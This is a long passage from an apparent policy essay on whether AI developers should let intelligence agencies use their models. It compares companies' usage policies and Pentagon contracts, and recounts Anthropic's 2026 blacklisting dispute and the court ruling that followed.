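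How much a helper contributes to a wrong depends partly on how directly the help leads to it, and on whether the helper can reverse that help. When the Israeli army used OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, many other people's decisions lay between OpenAI's work and any arrest or air strike. A developer that builds a custom model for an agency is closer to what the agency does with it. If the agency runs the model on its own network, the developer may also find it harder to withdraw its help.

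Engineers who work inside an agency are even closer to any wrong it commits. Reagle argues that a researcher who improves a facial-recognition algorithm contributes to a wrong, while consultants who install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people commit the wrong jointly with the regime. This may be too harsh on some technical staff. Lepora and Goodin consider a scientist who works on a nuclear bomb purely for pay and to someone else's specification to be complicit rather than a joint wrongdoer. The Anthropic engineers who reportedly build applications for the NSA could fall into either category, depending on whether they help decide what the applications are for.

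Complicity can still be the best available choice. Lepora and Goodin had humanitarian work in mind, where an aid group may have to give supplies to a warlord to feed starving people. They would accept this as the lesser evil but still hold that the aid group had done something wrong. Similarly, a developer might reasonably help an agency that prevents attacks but sometimes abuses its powers. The developer should then count those abuses among the harms of its decision.

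### "Someone else will supply it"

In 2014 the Hong Kong police used British-made tear gas against pro-democracy protesters. Philip Hammond, then Britain's foreign secretary, called this "a rather immaterial point", because the police could have bought the gas from the United States. Christensen's *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* calls this reasoning the inconsequence argument. The same reasoning appears in Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), which discusses a scientist who wishes that his country did no research on chemical and biological weapons, but works on them because another scientist would take his place if he refused.

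AI developers are well placed to make this argument because the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, has contracts with several of them. In February 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that if the Pentagon dropped the company, it would help with a smooth move to another provider.

Christensen points out that a seller has to know that rivals exist and also whether they would supply the same quantity, at the same price and at the same time. A rival's model might be worse at finding software flaws or arrive six months later, and either would benefit the agency's targets. An extra supplier can also push prices down, so the buyer can afford more. The Stimson Center's *If we don’t sell it, someone else will* (2023) finds that arms buyers do not switch suppliers as easily as the slogan suggests.

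Some British export licences set no limit on quantity, and Christensen argues that a government cannot claim a sale makes no difference when it does not know how much it has allowed. Similarly, a developer that accepts an "any lawful use" clause has agreed to unspecified uses, so it can hardly know that a rival would have supported all of them equally well.

Lepora and Goodin would still assign some responsibility to a supplier that others could replace. In a firing squad of four, each shot could kill the victim even if the other three guns jammed. They call a contribution more "central" if it is essential to the wrong in a larger share of likely scenarios. If there is a one-in-five chance that no rival could provide a good enough model in time for an operation, the developer's model is essential in a fifth of the scenarios, weighted by probability. A sole supplier's model would be essential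 in all of them, so the developer bears less of the blame than a sole supplier would, but still some.

Some philosophers would object even if the sale made no difference. Bernard Williams imagined a traveller, Jim, who meets a soldier about to shoot twenty villagers. The soldier will spare nineteen if Jim kills one, and many people think Jim may do it. Victor Tadros changed the story so that the soldier intends to kill only one villager and offers Jim jellybeans to kill the villager himself. The villager dies either way, but Jim would surely be wrong to accept.

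A developer that takes over a wrongful task for the money looks more like Jim with the jellybeans, though Christensen notes that Jim intends the death, while an arms seller may only foresee how the buyer will use the weapons. A developer could also say that it imposes safeguards its replacement would not. This is a better defence because it claims that the developer's involvement reduces the harm, but it works only if the safeguards actually limit what the agency does.

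Christensen's own objection is that selling arms to a regime insults its victims, who reasonably conclude that the seller does not care about them. Each new seller's offer adds another insult, even if the regime buys from only one. The objection applies less well to espionage, because the targets seldom know who supplied the tools. It is stronger when a company publicly says it wants an agency's business.

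If other companies could easily supply the agency, a developer's refusal would do the agency little harm. A developer cannot consistently say that its help is vital to national security and also that it makes no difference.

### Four positions

Kant would have refused all espionage. He feared that spying in wartime would continue into peacetime and destroy the trust that a lasting peace requires. A developer has further reasons to refuse, because it cannot inspect secret operations or easily recover a tool that an agency has misused, and its product could help every agency deceive more people. Fabre holds that causing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, which also favours refusal when the facts are unclear.

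But allowing harm still needs a justification. If a developer could help to expose a planned massacre and declines, the victims suffer the consequences. In CREST's *Intelligence ethics not an oxymoron*, Omand cites John Stuart Mill's point that people can do evil by failing to act as well as by acting. A developer that refuses all espionage could reduce the harm it allows by helping agencies to defend networks or study public material, neither of which requires stealing secrets.

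Amodei wants to serve democracies against autocracies. In his statement, he supports lawful foreign intelligence but opposes mass domestic surveillance. The case for this is that democracies are more likely to use intelligence to protect people's rights, and more likely to discover and correct abuses. If autocracies will spy with AI anyway, democracies without it will be less able to defend themselves.

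This position is harder to defend when the targets are foreigners. Omand and Phythian describe a "liberal dilemma", in which states committed to universal human rights spy on people abroad for the benefit of their own citizens. Germans and Kenyans, for example, have no say over the NSA because they cannot vote in US elections. Democracies also spy on one another, and a plan to resist autocracies does not explain why a developer should help them do so.

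The Pentagon would leave the choice to elected government. According to Amodei, it said it would contract only with AI companies that accept "any lawful use". The CIA's Michael Ellis took a similar view. Officials know about threats that companies cannot see, and voters can remove the politicians who direct them. If each developer set its own limits, a few unelected executives could shape national security policy without answering to anyone. Amodei partly agrees, saying that military decisions belong to the Pentagon, not to private companies.

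Bellaby's work gives reason to doubt how much control voters have over intelligence agencies. In the United States, the president controls most of the secret information that Congress would need to uncover wrongdoing, and judges tend to defer to the executive's claims about secrecy. The court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance holds its proceedings in secret, which leaves little room for appeal or outside criticism. Bellaby proposes that independent experts review operations as they happen and decide for themselves what to make public.

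The argument for leaving the choice to government also has a gap. An elected government may be entitled to decide what its agencies do without being entitled to any particular company's help. A citizen can turn down a job at the CIA without usurping the president's authority, and a company that turns down a contract seems to be in a similar position, at least while others are willing to do the work.

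Fabre's principles in *Spying Through a Glass Darkly* imply the same rules for every state. Gartin (2023), reviewing the book in a CIA journal, quotes her principle that "We cannot claim a fundamental right that we deny to others." Miller likewise argues that a principle of reciprocity governs espionage, which just war theory lacks. A developer that applies the same rules to every state avoids excusing its own government for what it condemns in others. It also gives foreign customers a reason to believe that its limits reflect more than patriotism.

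A developer can apply the same rules to every state without selling to every side. If the rules did require that, they would be much less attractive. A developer could require independent oversight of any agency it serves, which would exclude China's Ministry of State Security but might allow some European agencies. It could also refuse the same work to everyone.

### One operation, several states

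In 2015 the United States disclosed that hackers had taken the records of millions of government workers from the federal Office of Personnel Management (OPM). Federal News Network's *U.S. intelligence chief calls China ‘leading suspect’ in OPM breach* quotes James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, as saying "you have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did". Michael Hayden, who had led both the NSA and the CIA, called it "honorable espionage work", according to The Hill's *Ex-CIA head*. He said he would have taken the equivalent Chinese records without thinking twice.

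The theft forced the CIA to evacuate employees from China quickly, according to Techdirt's *US Intelligence Community's Cavalier Attitude Towards OPM Hack* (2015). Clapper and Hayden nevertheless judged China by the standard they applied to themselves.

Suppose an American developer's model finds a way into a country's personnel system, copies the files and picks out people worth recruiting. In one case the NSA uses it on China, and in the other China's Ministry of State Security uses it on the United States. Nearly every American developer would treat the two cases differently, and six differences might justify doing so.

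**Citizenship.** An American company has ties to Americans that it does not have to Chinese people. In Fabre's example, an American and a Briton both pass American secrets to China, but only the American commits treason. Such ties give an American developer a good reason not to help China against Americans. But they give a Chinese developer the same reason to refuse the NSA, and they give an American company no reason to treat Britain differently from China, since both are foreign.

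Loyalty to one's own state also has limits. Fabre writes that nobody can validly pledge loyalty to leaders who pursue an unjust policy, any more than to a Mafia boss. Parry goes further and suggests that people have a special reason to stop wrongdoing by their own community. If so, an American developer should scrutinise the NSA's requests more closely than a foreign developer would need to.

**Democratic mandate.** American voters can authorise their government to act for them, but they cannot waive the rights of Chinese officials. Their mandate therefore bears more on who may order the theft of secrets than on whether the theft wrongs its targets. Fabre bases the right to secrecy partly on democratic self-government, which suggests that a democracy's secrets have a protection that an autocracy's lack.

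This supports treating the two thefts differently, but it has consequences that American agencies would dislike. It would count against helping the NSA spy on friendly democracies, particularly when the aim is only a better negotiating position. It would also allow developers to help the agencies of many elected governments outside America's alliances.

*Principled Spying* distinguishes liberal from illiberal intelligence work by civilian oversight, legal control, public disclosure of general policy and the power to investigate abuses. These safeguards matter particularly to a developer because it cannot see most of what an agency does. If an independent body reviews the work, there is some evidence that the agency uses the developer's tools properly, whereas there is little or no such evidence about China's Ministry of State Security.

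I consider this the best of the six reasons.

A standard based on independent oversight applies to the developer's own government too, and would rule out domestic programmes that no independent body can examine. It would also favour a foreign agency over an American one if the foreign agency had stronger oversight. In Britain, for example, a senior judge reviews the warrants that ministers sign for the most intrusive investigations.

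Bellaby considers people legitimate targets for intelligence agencies if they pose a threat or have accepted a role in national security. Chinese and American intelligence officers both fit this description, but a clerk in either country's agriculture ministry probably does not. Copying a government's whole personnel system captures the records of officers and clerks alike, so a developer that cares who is targeted should object whether China or the United States does the copying, or insist in both cases on a narrower search.

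American officials rely heavily on purpose to distinguish state espionage from commercial theft. Clapper told the Senate that the theft of personnel records was espionage, unlike stealing companies' secrets to benefit another country's industry. In 2015, China and the United States each pledged not to steal trade secrets by hacking for commercial advantage. Fox News' *Former CIA chief not a big fan of new China-US cyber agreement* reports that Hayden saw this as China accepting the American definition of legitimate espionage. The Washington Times (2016) reported that Hayden also considered Russia's theft of Democratic Party emails ordinary state espionage, but thought Russia went too far by using them as a weapon.

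A rule about purpose would exclude some work for friendly governments. Australia's alleged bugging of Timor-Leste during oil and gas negotiations would fail Fabre's test if the aim was only to get a better deal. British agencies are allowed to act to protect the country's economic well-being from outside threats, which could cover anything from preventing a banking collapse to helping exporters. Fabre's test would also allow some economic spying by other states. Parry's example is a developing country that spies on a drug company to negotiate a fair price for life-saving medicine.

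A developer could judge requests by the method involved, and refuse to help with blackmail or sexual entrapment whoever asks. This rule gives no reason to prefer the NSA's theft to China's, since the method is the same. It might permit mild work for a rival, such as translating newspapers. It also leaves open what to do with information that someone else obtained by wrongful methods. Fabre would tentatively let a state use an ally's intelligence about a coming invasion even if the ally got it through sexual blackmail, provided other sources support it.

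A developer rarely supplies a tool for a single operation, so comparing the same operation by two different states leaves out what else each state might do with the tool. Omand distinguishes between creating a capacity to gather intelligence and using it, and a general-purpose model is mostly capacity. China's Ministry of State Security also handles political security inside the country, so a model that sorts stolen American files could later sort files on Chinese dissidents. This is a strong reason to refuse the ministry, even if the theft itself is no worse than the NSA's. But it depends on how an agency is likely to use the tool, and for an American agency that can change with its leaders, its legal powers and the people it is told to watch.

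## What do developers' usage policies and contracts allow?

Once an agency has a general-purpose model, written terms are a developer's main way to limit what the agency does with it. The usage policies developers publish for all customers would rule out most espionage, but the terms they negotiate with governments can permit some of it. The public has seen very little of those negotiated terms.

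### Anthropic's public rules

The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms. The policy does not mention espionage, but its rules on computer access, tracking and deception cover much of what spies do.

Anthropic's usage policy bars users from finding or exploiting flaws in a computer system "without authorization of the system owner". It also bars them from making tools to intercept other people's communications, hiding remote-access software in a device or writing malware. The company's *Usage policy update* (2025) introduced this section, citing the risk of malware and large-scale attacks. The rule requires the owner's permission even when a president or minister has made a break-in lawful at home. A foreign ministry will never authorise the NSA to read its email, so the ban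 covers lawful state hacking as well as crime.

The surveillance rule forbids users from tracking a person without consent by monitoring their location, movements, online activity, communications or associations. It also covers "analysis of previously collected data", so an agency could not use Claude to track one caller through a store of intercepted calls, even if someone else had collected them. The policy does allow aggregated or anonymised analysis, which would let an agency study traffic patterns.

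Users also may not run fake personas to mislead people about who is behind them. An intelligence officer who befriends a scientist online under an invented name would break this rule. Another rule bars users from hiding who is paying for messages meant to influence the public or officials, and a government that secretly funds a foreign news site would probably break it.

In the invented operation against a friendly country's foreign ministry, these rules would stop the NSA at the first step, finding a way into the mail server. An agency could still translate foreign newspapers, write software or test its own networks, because the policy doesn't exclude any industry or line of business as such.

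The same policy lets Anthropic sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that "tailor use restrictions to that customer's public mission and ...". The contract's restrictions and safeguards must be adequate, "in Anthropic's judgment", to limit the harms. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, which records the same wording in a version from March 2026, points out that this makes the company the sole judge.

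The clause is very broad. It is not limited to the American government or to democracies, and it leaves every ban open to negotiation. It also does not require Anthropic to disclose what it has agreed to.

### What Anthropic has permitted

In June 2024 Anthropic described contract exceptions that allowed "carefully selected government agencies" to use its models for "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis". Its examples were fighting human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and giving early warning of military action so that diplomats have time to prevent it. Anthropic had just made its Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet models available to American intelligence agencies through Amazon's cloud marketplace.

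Few people would object to those uses, but the permission covers more than the examples. Estimating how far a friendly government will compromise in trade talks is also foreign intelligence analysis, and an American agency may well have legal authority to do it.

All other restrictions still applied, including those on disinformation, designing or using weapons, censorship and "malicious cyber operations". An agency might not consider its own authorised break-in malicious, but permission to analyse intelligence hardly covers stealing it. The NSA could therefore have used Claude to translate and sort the foreign ministry's email once it had the messages, but not to break into the server. The exceptions also applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2, the second level on Anthropic's scale of how dangerous a model could be. More dangerous models would have needed a new decision.

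In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of custom models for American agencies that handle classified information. The models refuse less often when given classified material, according to The Washington Times (2025). Anthropic said agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" already had them. It expected agencies to use them for intelligence analysis, threat assessment, strategic planning and "operational support", which could mean anything from arranging transport to helping with a live operation.

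Anthropic was considering wider uses by October 2025. Axios' *Scoop*, which relies on one unnamed source, lists four planned changes:

- Customers such as the Pentagon could use Claude Gov to conduct cyber operations, with a person involved. Until then they had used Claude only for tasks such as analysing cyber threats.
- Claude could make recommendations about foreign intelligence, as well as analyse it.
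- Customers could generate military content, such as war games and training materials for intelligence officers.
- Customers could experiment with possible future uses in a closed test environment, which Anthropic had previously restricted.

The first change would remove the most important limit that remained in 2024, because Claude could then help with the break-in itself. The second is less dramatic but could affect more people. A model could begin to choose targets, for example by recommending that an officer watch a suspect's brother, rather than only summarising the suspect's messages and leaving the officer to decide what to do next.

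Anthropic did not respond to Axios about the plan. According to reports based on anonymous sources, its engineers help the NSA use Mythos in offensive cyber operations. These reports suggest that Anthropic has since relaxed the rule for at least one agency, but the contract terms are not public.

### How other developers' terms compare

OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024 and now allows some of them with its permission. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, bar customers from using its services for "national security, law enforcement, or intelligence purposes without our review and approval". The 2025 version had the same requirement but did not mention law enforcement.

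OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) also sets out the principles the company uses to decide which national security partnerships to accept. David Kris, a former national security official, helped draft them. OpenAI writes that they do not "categorically exclude" intelligence or offensive military operations. They do exclude mass domestic surveillance, attempts to evade the law or official oversight, and automated decisions that someone meets the legal standard for surveillance. A break-in at a foreign ministry could comply with these principles if American law allowed it and people made the important decisions.

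OpenAI's February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon is narrower. It excludes the NSA and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies unless they sign a new agreement, according to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026).

Google's customer rules contain no separate terms for governments. Its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans content that "tracks or monitors people without their consent" and content that helps with phishing or malware. Google may make exceptions "where harms are outweighed by substantial benefits to the public", and an intelligence agency would surely argue that its work qualifies.

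Unlike these rules, Google's AI principles cover what the company itself will do. The Intercept reports that in February 2025 Google dropped its pledges not to use AI for surveillance or for technologies whose main purpose is to injure people. The surveillance pledge had applied only to surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and because states disagree about those norms, it never clearly ruled out foreign espionage. Ordinary customers still may not use Google's models to track people.

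xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now does business as SpaceXSI. The acceptable use policy of SpaceXSI (2026) forbids "espionage, hacking, defrauding, defaming, scamming, or spamming", and contains no exception for governments. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) requires business customers to follow it. In July 2025 xAI also attached the policy it had at the time to its terms for US government buyers.

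In May 2026, however, SpaceX, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among eight companies with deals to put AI on the Pentagon's classified networks for "lawful operational use", according to The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"*. Espionage can be lawful under American law, so the Pentagon's terms appear to permit something that SpaceXSI's policy forbids. Which of them prevails depends on the contract, which is not public.

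Customers can download Meta's Llama models and run them on their own computers. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids uses related to "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", as did the Llama 3 policy. The ban appears in a list of activities that risk death or injury, so a lawyer could argue that it doesn't cover quietly copying a trade ministry's files.

Government agencies can ask Meta to allow a use that the policy forbids, and the company's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* says Meta will consider such requests case by case. In November 2024 Meta announced partners that would bring Llama to the American government, including the military. Fortune (2024) reported that one of them, Scale AI, was adapting Llama for national security missions. Meta also states that it cannot see what people enter into a downloaded model or what the model produces. Meta would therefore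 have little chance of noticing a forbidden use by an agency that never asked for permission.

| Developer and date | Espionage | Surveillance | Cyber operations | Government exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 12 November 2026 | Not named | No tracking "without that person's consent" | No exploiting flaws "without authorization of the system owner" | Contracts may "tailor use restrictions" |
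| OpenAI, 20 November 2026 | Intelligence purposes need "review and approval" | No monitoring or profiling of private information without authorisation | No "compromise, or breach of another's system" | "Case-by-case exceptions" |
| Google, 17 December 2024 | Not named | No tracking or monitoring "without their consent" | No "phishing, or malware" | None specific to governments; general exception for public benefit |
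| SpaceXSI, 14 August 2026 | Bans "espionage" | Bans "stalking, doxing" and violations of privacy | Bans "hacking" | None in the policy |
| Meta, Llama 4, 2025 | Bans "espionage" | No collecting private information without a legal right to it | Bans "malicious code, malware" | Case by case, on request |

The wording of a public ban is weak evidence of how willing a company is to work with the military or spies. SpaceXSI and Meta are the only ones of these developers that forbid espionage by name, and both have sought American military business. OpenAI's policy looks more permissive, but it is clearer about what an agency must do to get approval.

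### The Pentagon contracts of July 2025

In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, but released few details at the time. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported that the companies would help the Pentagon develop ways to use AI in important national security missions.

More details became public in September 2026, after The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and received more than 400 pages of contracts and amendments. Under the original contracts, each company agreed to build prototypes of AI tools to "improve military advantage" or help with military decisions. All four contracts list intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems among the areas in which the Pentagon hoped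 to refine the companies' models. The Pentagon could give the companies test datasets for its own uses.

Google also agreed to brief the Pentagon on "AI tactics and techniques of adversaries", in classified and unclassified meetings. A company that gives such briefings supplies intelligence as well as the tools to analyse it.

By March 2026 the Pentagon was using Anthropic's technology under this programme to analyse imagery and other intelligence data, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), a New York Times explainer. The other three companies' models were not yet on classified systems. The companies therefore knew from the start that intelligence analysis was one purpose of the work. The published passages contain no information about which agencies supplied the data or whom it concerned.

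The government blacked out much of the rest. Later versions of the contracts added items for the companies to deliver, but the government removed the descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. OpenAI's amended contract of 27 February 2026 has a section headed "System Oversight" that is entirely blacked out.

None of the released papers for Google and xAI has an oversight section. This is only weak evidence that those companies agreed to less oversight, because the government has not yet released their agreements for classified networks, where such a section would most likely appear.

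The records also cast some doubt on OpenAI's claim that the phrase "minimal refusal rates" comes from a draft. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and the one containing the phrase was not marked as a draft. A separate paper, which OpenAI and the government signed on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI accepted an amendment with the same version number. OpenAI's claim could still be true if the two sides changed the text and kept the number. The government could settle the matter by releasing the signed text without redactions.

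Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in warfare, told The Intercept that such close cooperation casts some doubt on the limits that companies say they have placed on the military. OpenAI, however, argues that its engineers' presence makes its limits easier to enforce, and an engineer who works beside the users is more likely to notice a forbidden use than one in San Francisco. But engineers who depend on the customer for access, and whose employer wants the contract renewed, may be slow to report it. The contracts don't show whether anyone has enforced a limit.

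Another provision has the companies forecast the risks of their own future models for the Pentagon. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, calls this a conflict of interest and would prefer independent assessments. A developer knows its unreleased models better than any outsider, so its forecasts are useful, but the Pentagon needs some way to check them.

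### What secret exceptions hide

Suppose a journalist in Berlin wants to know whether the NSA may use Claude to read her email. Anthropic's public policy forbids tracking her without her consent, but another clause lets the company waive that rule for a government. The 2024 announcement suggests that the agency may analyse her messages if it has legal authority to collect them. She cannot tell whether the announcement still describes the NSA's contract, or whether the contract gives journalists any special protection.

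She also might not find out if the terms changed. Anthropic could permit cyber operations, as it reportedly planned, without changing its public policy. Changes to a public policy can also be easy to miss. OpenAI removed its ban on military and warfare uses in January 2024, and the changelog in its policies describes that revision as an update to make the policies "clearer".

OpenAI expects its decisions on particular requests to build up into something like case law that gradually shows what its principles mean in practice. But it promises to share these precedents only within the company, and only as far as secrecy allows. Outside readers of the principles therefore won't see how OpenAI has applied them.

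The Brennan Center, an American legal institute, reports that the guardrails on military AI are often hidden from Congress as well as the public. The Pentagon itself may lack the data it needs to monitor many of the systems because companies treat them as proprietary. The government also keeps its operations secret from the developers, so possibly nobody can check the whole arrangement.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable. Publishing a contract that described exactly how a model helps the NSA enter foreign networks would help the owners of those networks keep the agency out. But a developer can say what kinds of work it permits without describing any operation, as Anthropic did in 2024. It could also agree to release passages that the government withheld only to protect the developer's confidentiality.

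Publishing extracts from a contract only partly shows outsiders what it allows. OpenAI posted several clauses of its Pentagon agreement within days of signing it, but neither the company nor the government would release the full contract when The Intercept (2026) asked that March. A prohibition in one clause may have an exception in another or depend on a definition elsewhere, so readers of an extract have to trust that the company left out nothing that changes its meaning.

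## What happens when a developer refuses some uses to its own government?

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The government responded by shutting the company out of defence work, and the two sides are still in court. Only the surveillance limit bears directly on intelligence, and it was narrow, because Anthropic had already agreed to a good deal of spying on foreigners.

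Judge Rita Lin gave the fullest public account of the dispute in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's published policy leaves unclear whether the company allows intelligence work beyond analysis, but according to the order, its terms for the Pentagon by January 2026 permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The exceptions Anthropic announced in 2024 had covered only the analysis. Under the newer terms, the company would probably have had no contractual objection if the NSA had used Claude to break into a foreign ministry's mail server.

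Lin also found that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its terms. Claude Gov, its version of Claude for national security customers, gives each prompt a risk score. But Anthropic cannot see the scores and the software cannot block anything, so the company depends on the Pentagon to keep its word.

### From negotiation to blacklist

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its AI platform. It told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and allow the department and its contractors "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. From December, Dario Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering.

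On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to include "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services. This meant Anthropic was asking for an exception to a general policy, which is harder to grant than a change to one contract.

Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February. According to Lin's order, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger and the second that Claude was essential.

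Anthropic refused on 26 February. In his statement that day, Amodei supported AI for "lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence missions" but not for mass surveillance at home. His main example was the detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations that American agencies can buy without a warrant. An AI model can combine millions of these records, each revealing little by itself, into an account of almost anyone's life. This is currently legal and an "any lawful use" clause would allow it, so Anthropic wanted a limit in the contract.

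President Trump announced the next afternoon that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal". He ordered the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, even activity unrelated to defence.

On 2 March, Michael described Anthropic in a memo as an unacceptable threat to national security. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received it on 4 March. That morning, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

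### Who should set the limits?

Hegseth publicly appealed to democracy, writing that the president and the American people would decide what the armed forces do, "not unelected tech executives". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a more careful case for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. But he objects to a company supplying a critical system while keeping control over lawful military uses of it, because commanders then cannot be sure what the system will do.

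The Pentagon also complained that Anthropic's limits were vague, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). The complaint is fair about surveillance, because reasonable people could disagree about, for example, whether using Claude to search foreign intercepts that contain Americans' emails is "mass surveillance of Americans". Someone has to decide such cases, and the Pentagon did not want its supplier to do it.

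Michael alleged more specifically that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to a red line. An officer in the middle of an operation could hardly accept that. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage limits, and by Michael's own account the call would have been a way to relax a limit. But the arrangement he described shows how a fixed rule can become a veto once the company offers to make exceptions.

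The government's argument is strongest if public rules already limit what agencies do with AI. A framework accompanying President Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI set such rules for military and intelligence agencies. It prohibited them from using AI to track people solely for exercising constitutional rights such as free speech, and from circulating intelligence reports based only on AI output without warning readers. For other "high-impact" uses, agencies had to assess the risks, test the system and keep people in charge of it, though an agency's chief AI officer could waive these requirements. The framework did not generally forbid agencies to analyse data they had bought about Americans.

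In January 2025 Trump revoked the executive order that called for the memorandum. He also ordered reviews of the AI policies made under that order and of Biden's national security memoranda. It is unclear how much of the 2024 framework still applies. Lin does not mention the framework when describing the dispute. The policy that mattered in the negotiations was the one Hegseth issued in January 2026. He titled its section on responsible AI "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so on its face the policy would also cover the agency's AI contracts.

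Surveillance statutes still bind the agencies, but a president or defence secretary can change the rules written specifically for AI without asking Congress. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar, argues that contracts rather than laws or regulations increasingly set the rules for military AI, according to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026). If she is right, an "any lawful use" clause removes limits from one of the few places they are written down, rather than simply leaving the question to lawmakers.

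Anthropic gave two reasons for its limit on domestic surveillance. It told the Pentagon that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". It also warned that Claude might collect more information about U.S. persons than the user intended. The second reason is an ordinary warning from a supplier about what its product can do safely, and it is consistent with leaving policy to elected officials. The first is a political judgment that the law is inadequate. Hegseth was right that nobody elected Anthropic to make that judgment, though many people would agree with it.

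Still, Anthropic asked for less control than Hegseth implied. Amodei wrote that the company had never objected to a particular military operation. Michael cited a comment to a software vendor in which an unnamed Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in one operation. But Amodei told the Pentagon before the blacklisting that the company did not object to that use, and Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop it.

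### Support from rivals' staff, and what foreigners might say

Some employees of Anthropic's competitors supported it in court. Lin's order cites a brief by 38 employees of major AI companies, who warned that the government's actions would discourage experts from debating the dangers of their own technology. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in the Washington case "in Their Personal Capacities", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Retired senior military officers, 149 former judges and a group of Catholic theologians also supported the company in that case.

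OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in March that they might approve of one military action and oppose another, but "you don't get to weigh in on that." Techdirt's *Anthropic stories* quotes the remark from CNBC and argues that the debate over contract wording obscures the larger problem that Hegseth decides how the military uses the technology.

These critics and supporters mostly argued over whether Anthropic should have conceded more. People outside the United States could easily argue that it conceded too much. Neither of its red lines would protect a journalist in Berlin whose email the NSA reads, although a model can compile her scattered records into a profile as easily as an American's. Amodei's complaint that the law has not caught up with AI applies even more strongly to her.

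Anthropic could reply that Americans face a special danger from their own government, which can arrest them. That danger justifies a stricter rule at home, but it does not explain why the rule for foreigners should have no limit beyond American law.

### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The first, section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, applies to the Pentagon's national security systems. The second, section 4713 of Title 41, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 9 March, Anthropic challenged the designation under the first statute in San Francisco and the designation under the second in Washington.

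Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and gave judgment for Anthropic on 27 August. She decided the case on several grounds:

- **Free speech.** The First Amendment forbids the government to punish people for criticising it. Anthropic had kept similar limits for two years, during which the Pentagon gave it a Top Secret facility clearance. Officials recorded no concern about supply-chain risk until the disagreement became public. Lin concluded that they had acted in retaliation for the company's public statements.
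- **Due process.** Under the Fifth Amendment, the government should have told Anthropic about the allegations and let it respond before imposing the penalty. A response could have corrected a basic mistake. Michael's memo warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but the company has no access to a model once the Pentagon has installed it.
- **The statute's definition.** Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin read this as covering hidden attacks, and not a supplier that openly insists on contract terms.
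- **Procedure.** Hegseth did not explain to Congress which milder measures he had considered. Pentagon regulations also required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. The assessment came instead from Michael, who was negotiating the contract.

She also found the designation "arbitrary and capricious", the term American courts use for agency decisions that lack a reasoned basis. At the hearing, she asked the government's lawyer whether officials could lawfully end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and the lawyer would not answer yes or no.

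Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she stressed that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes. On her reasoning, the government can end its contract with a developer that refuses some uses, but it should not punish the developer more widely for saying why it refused.

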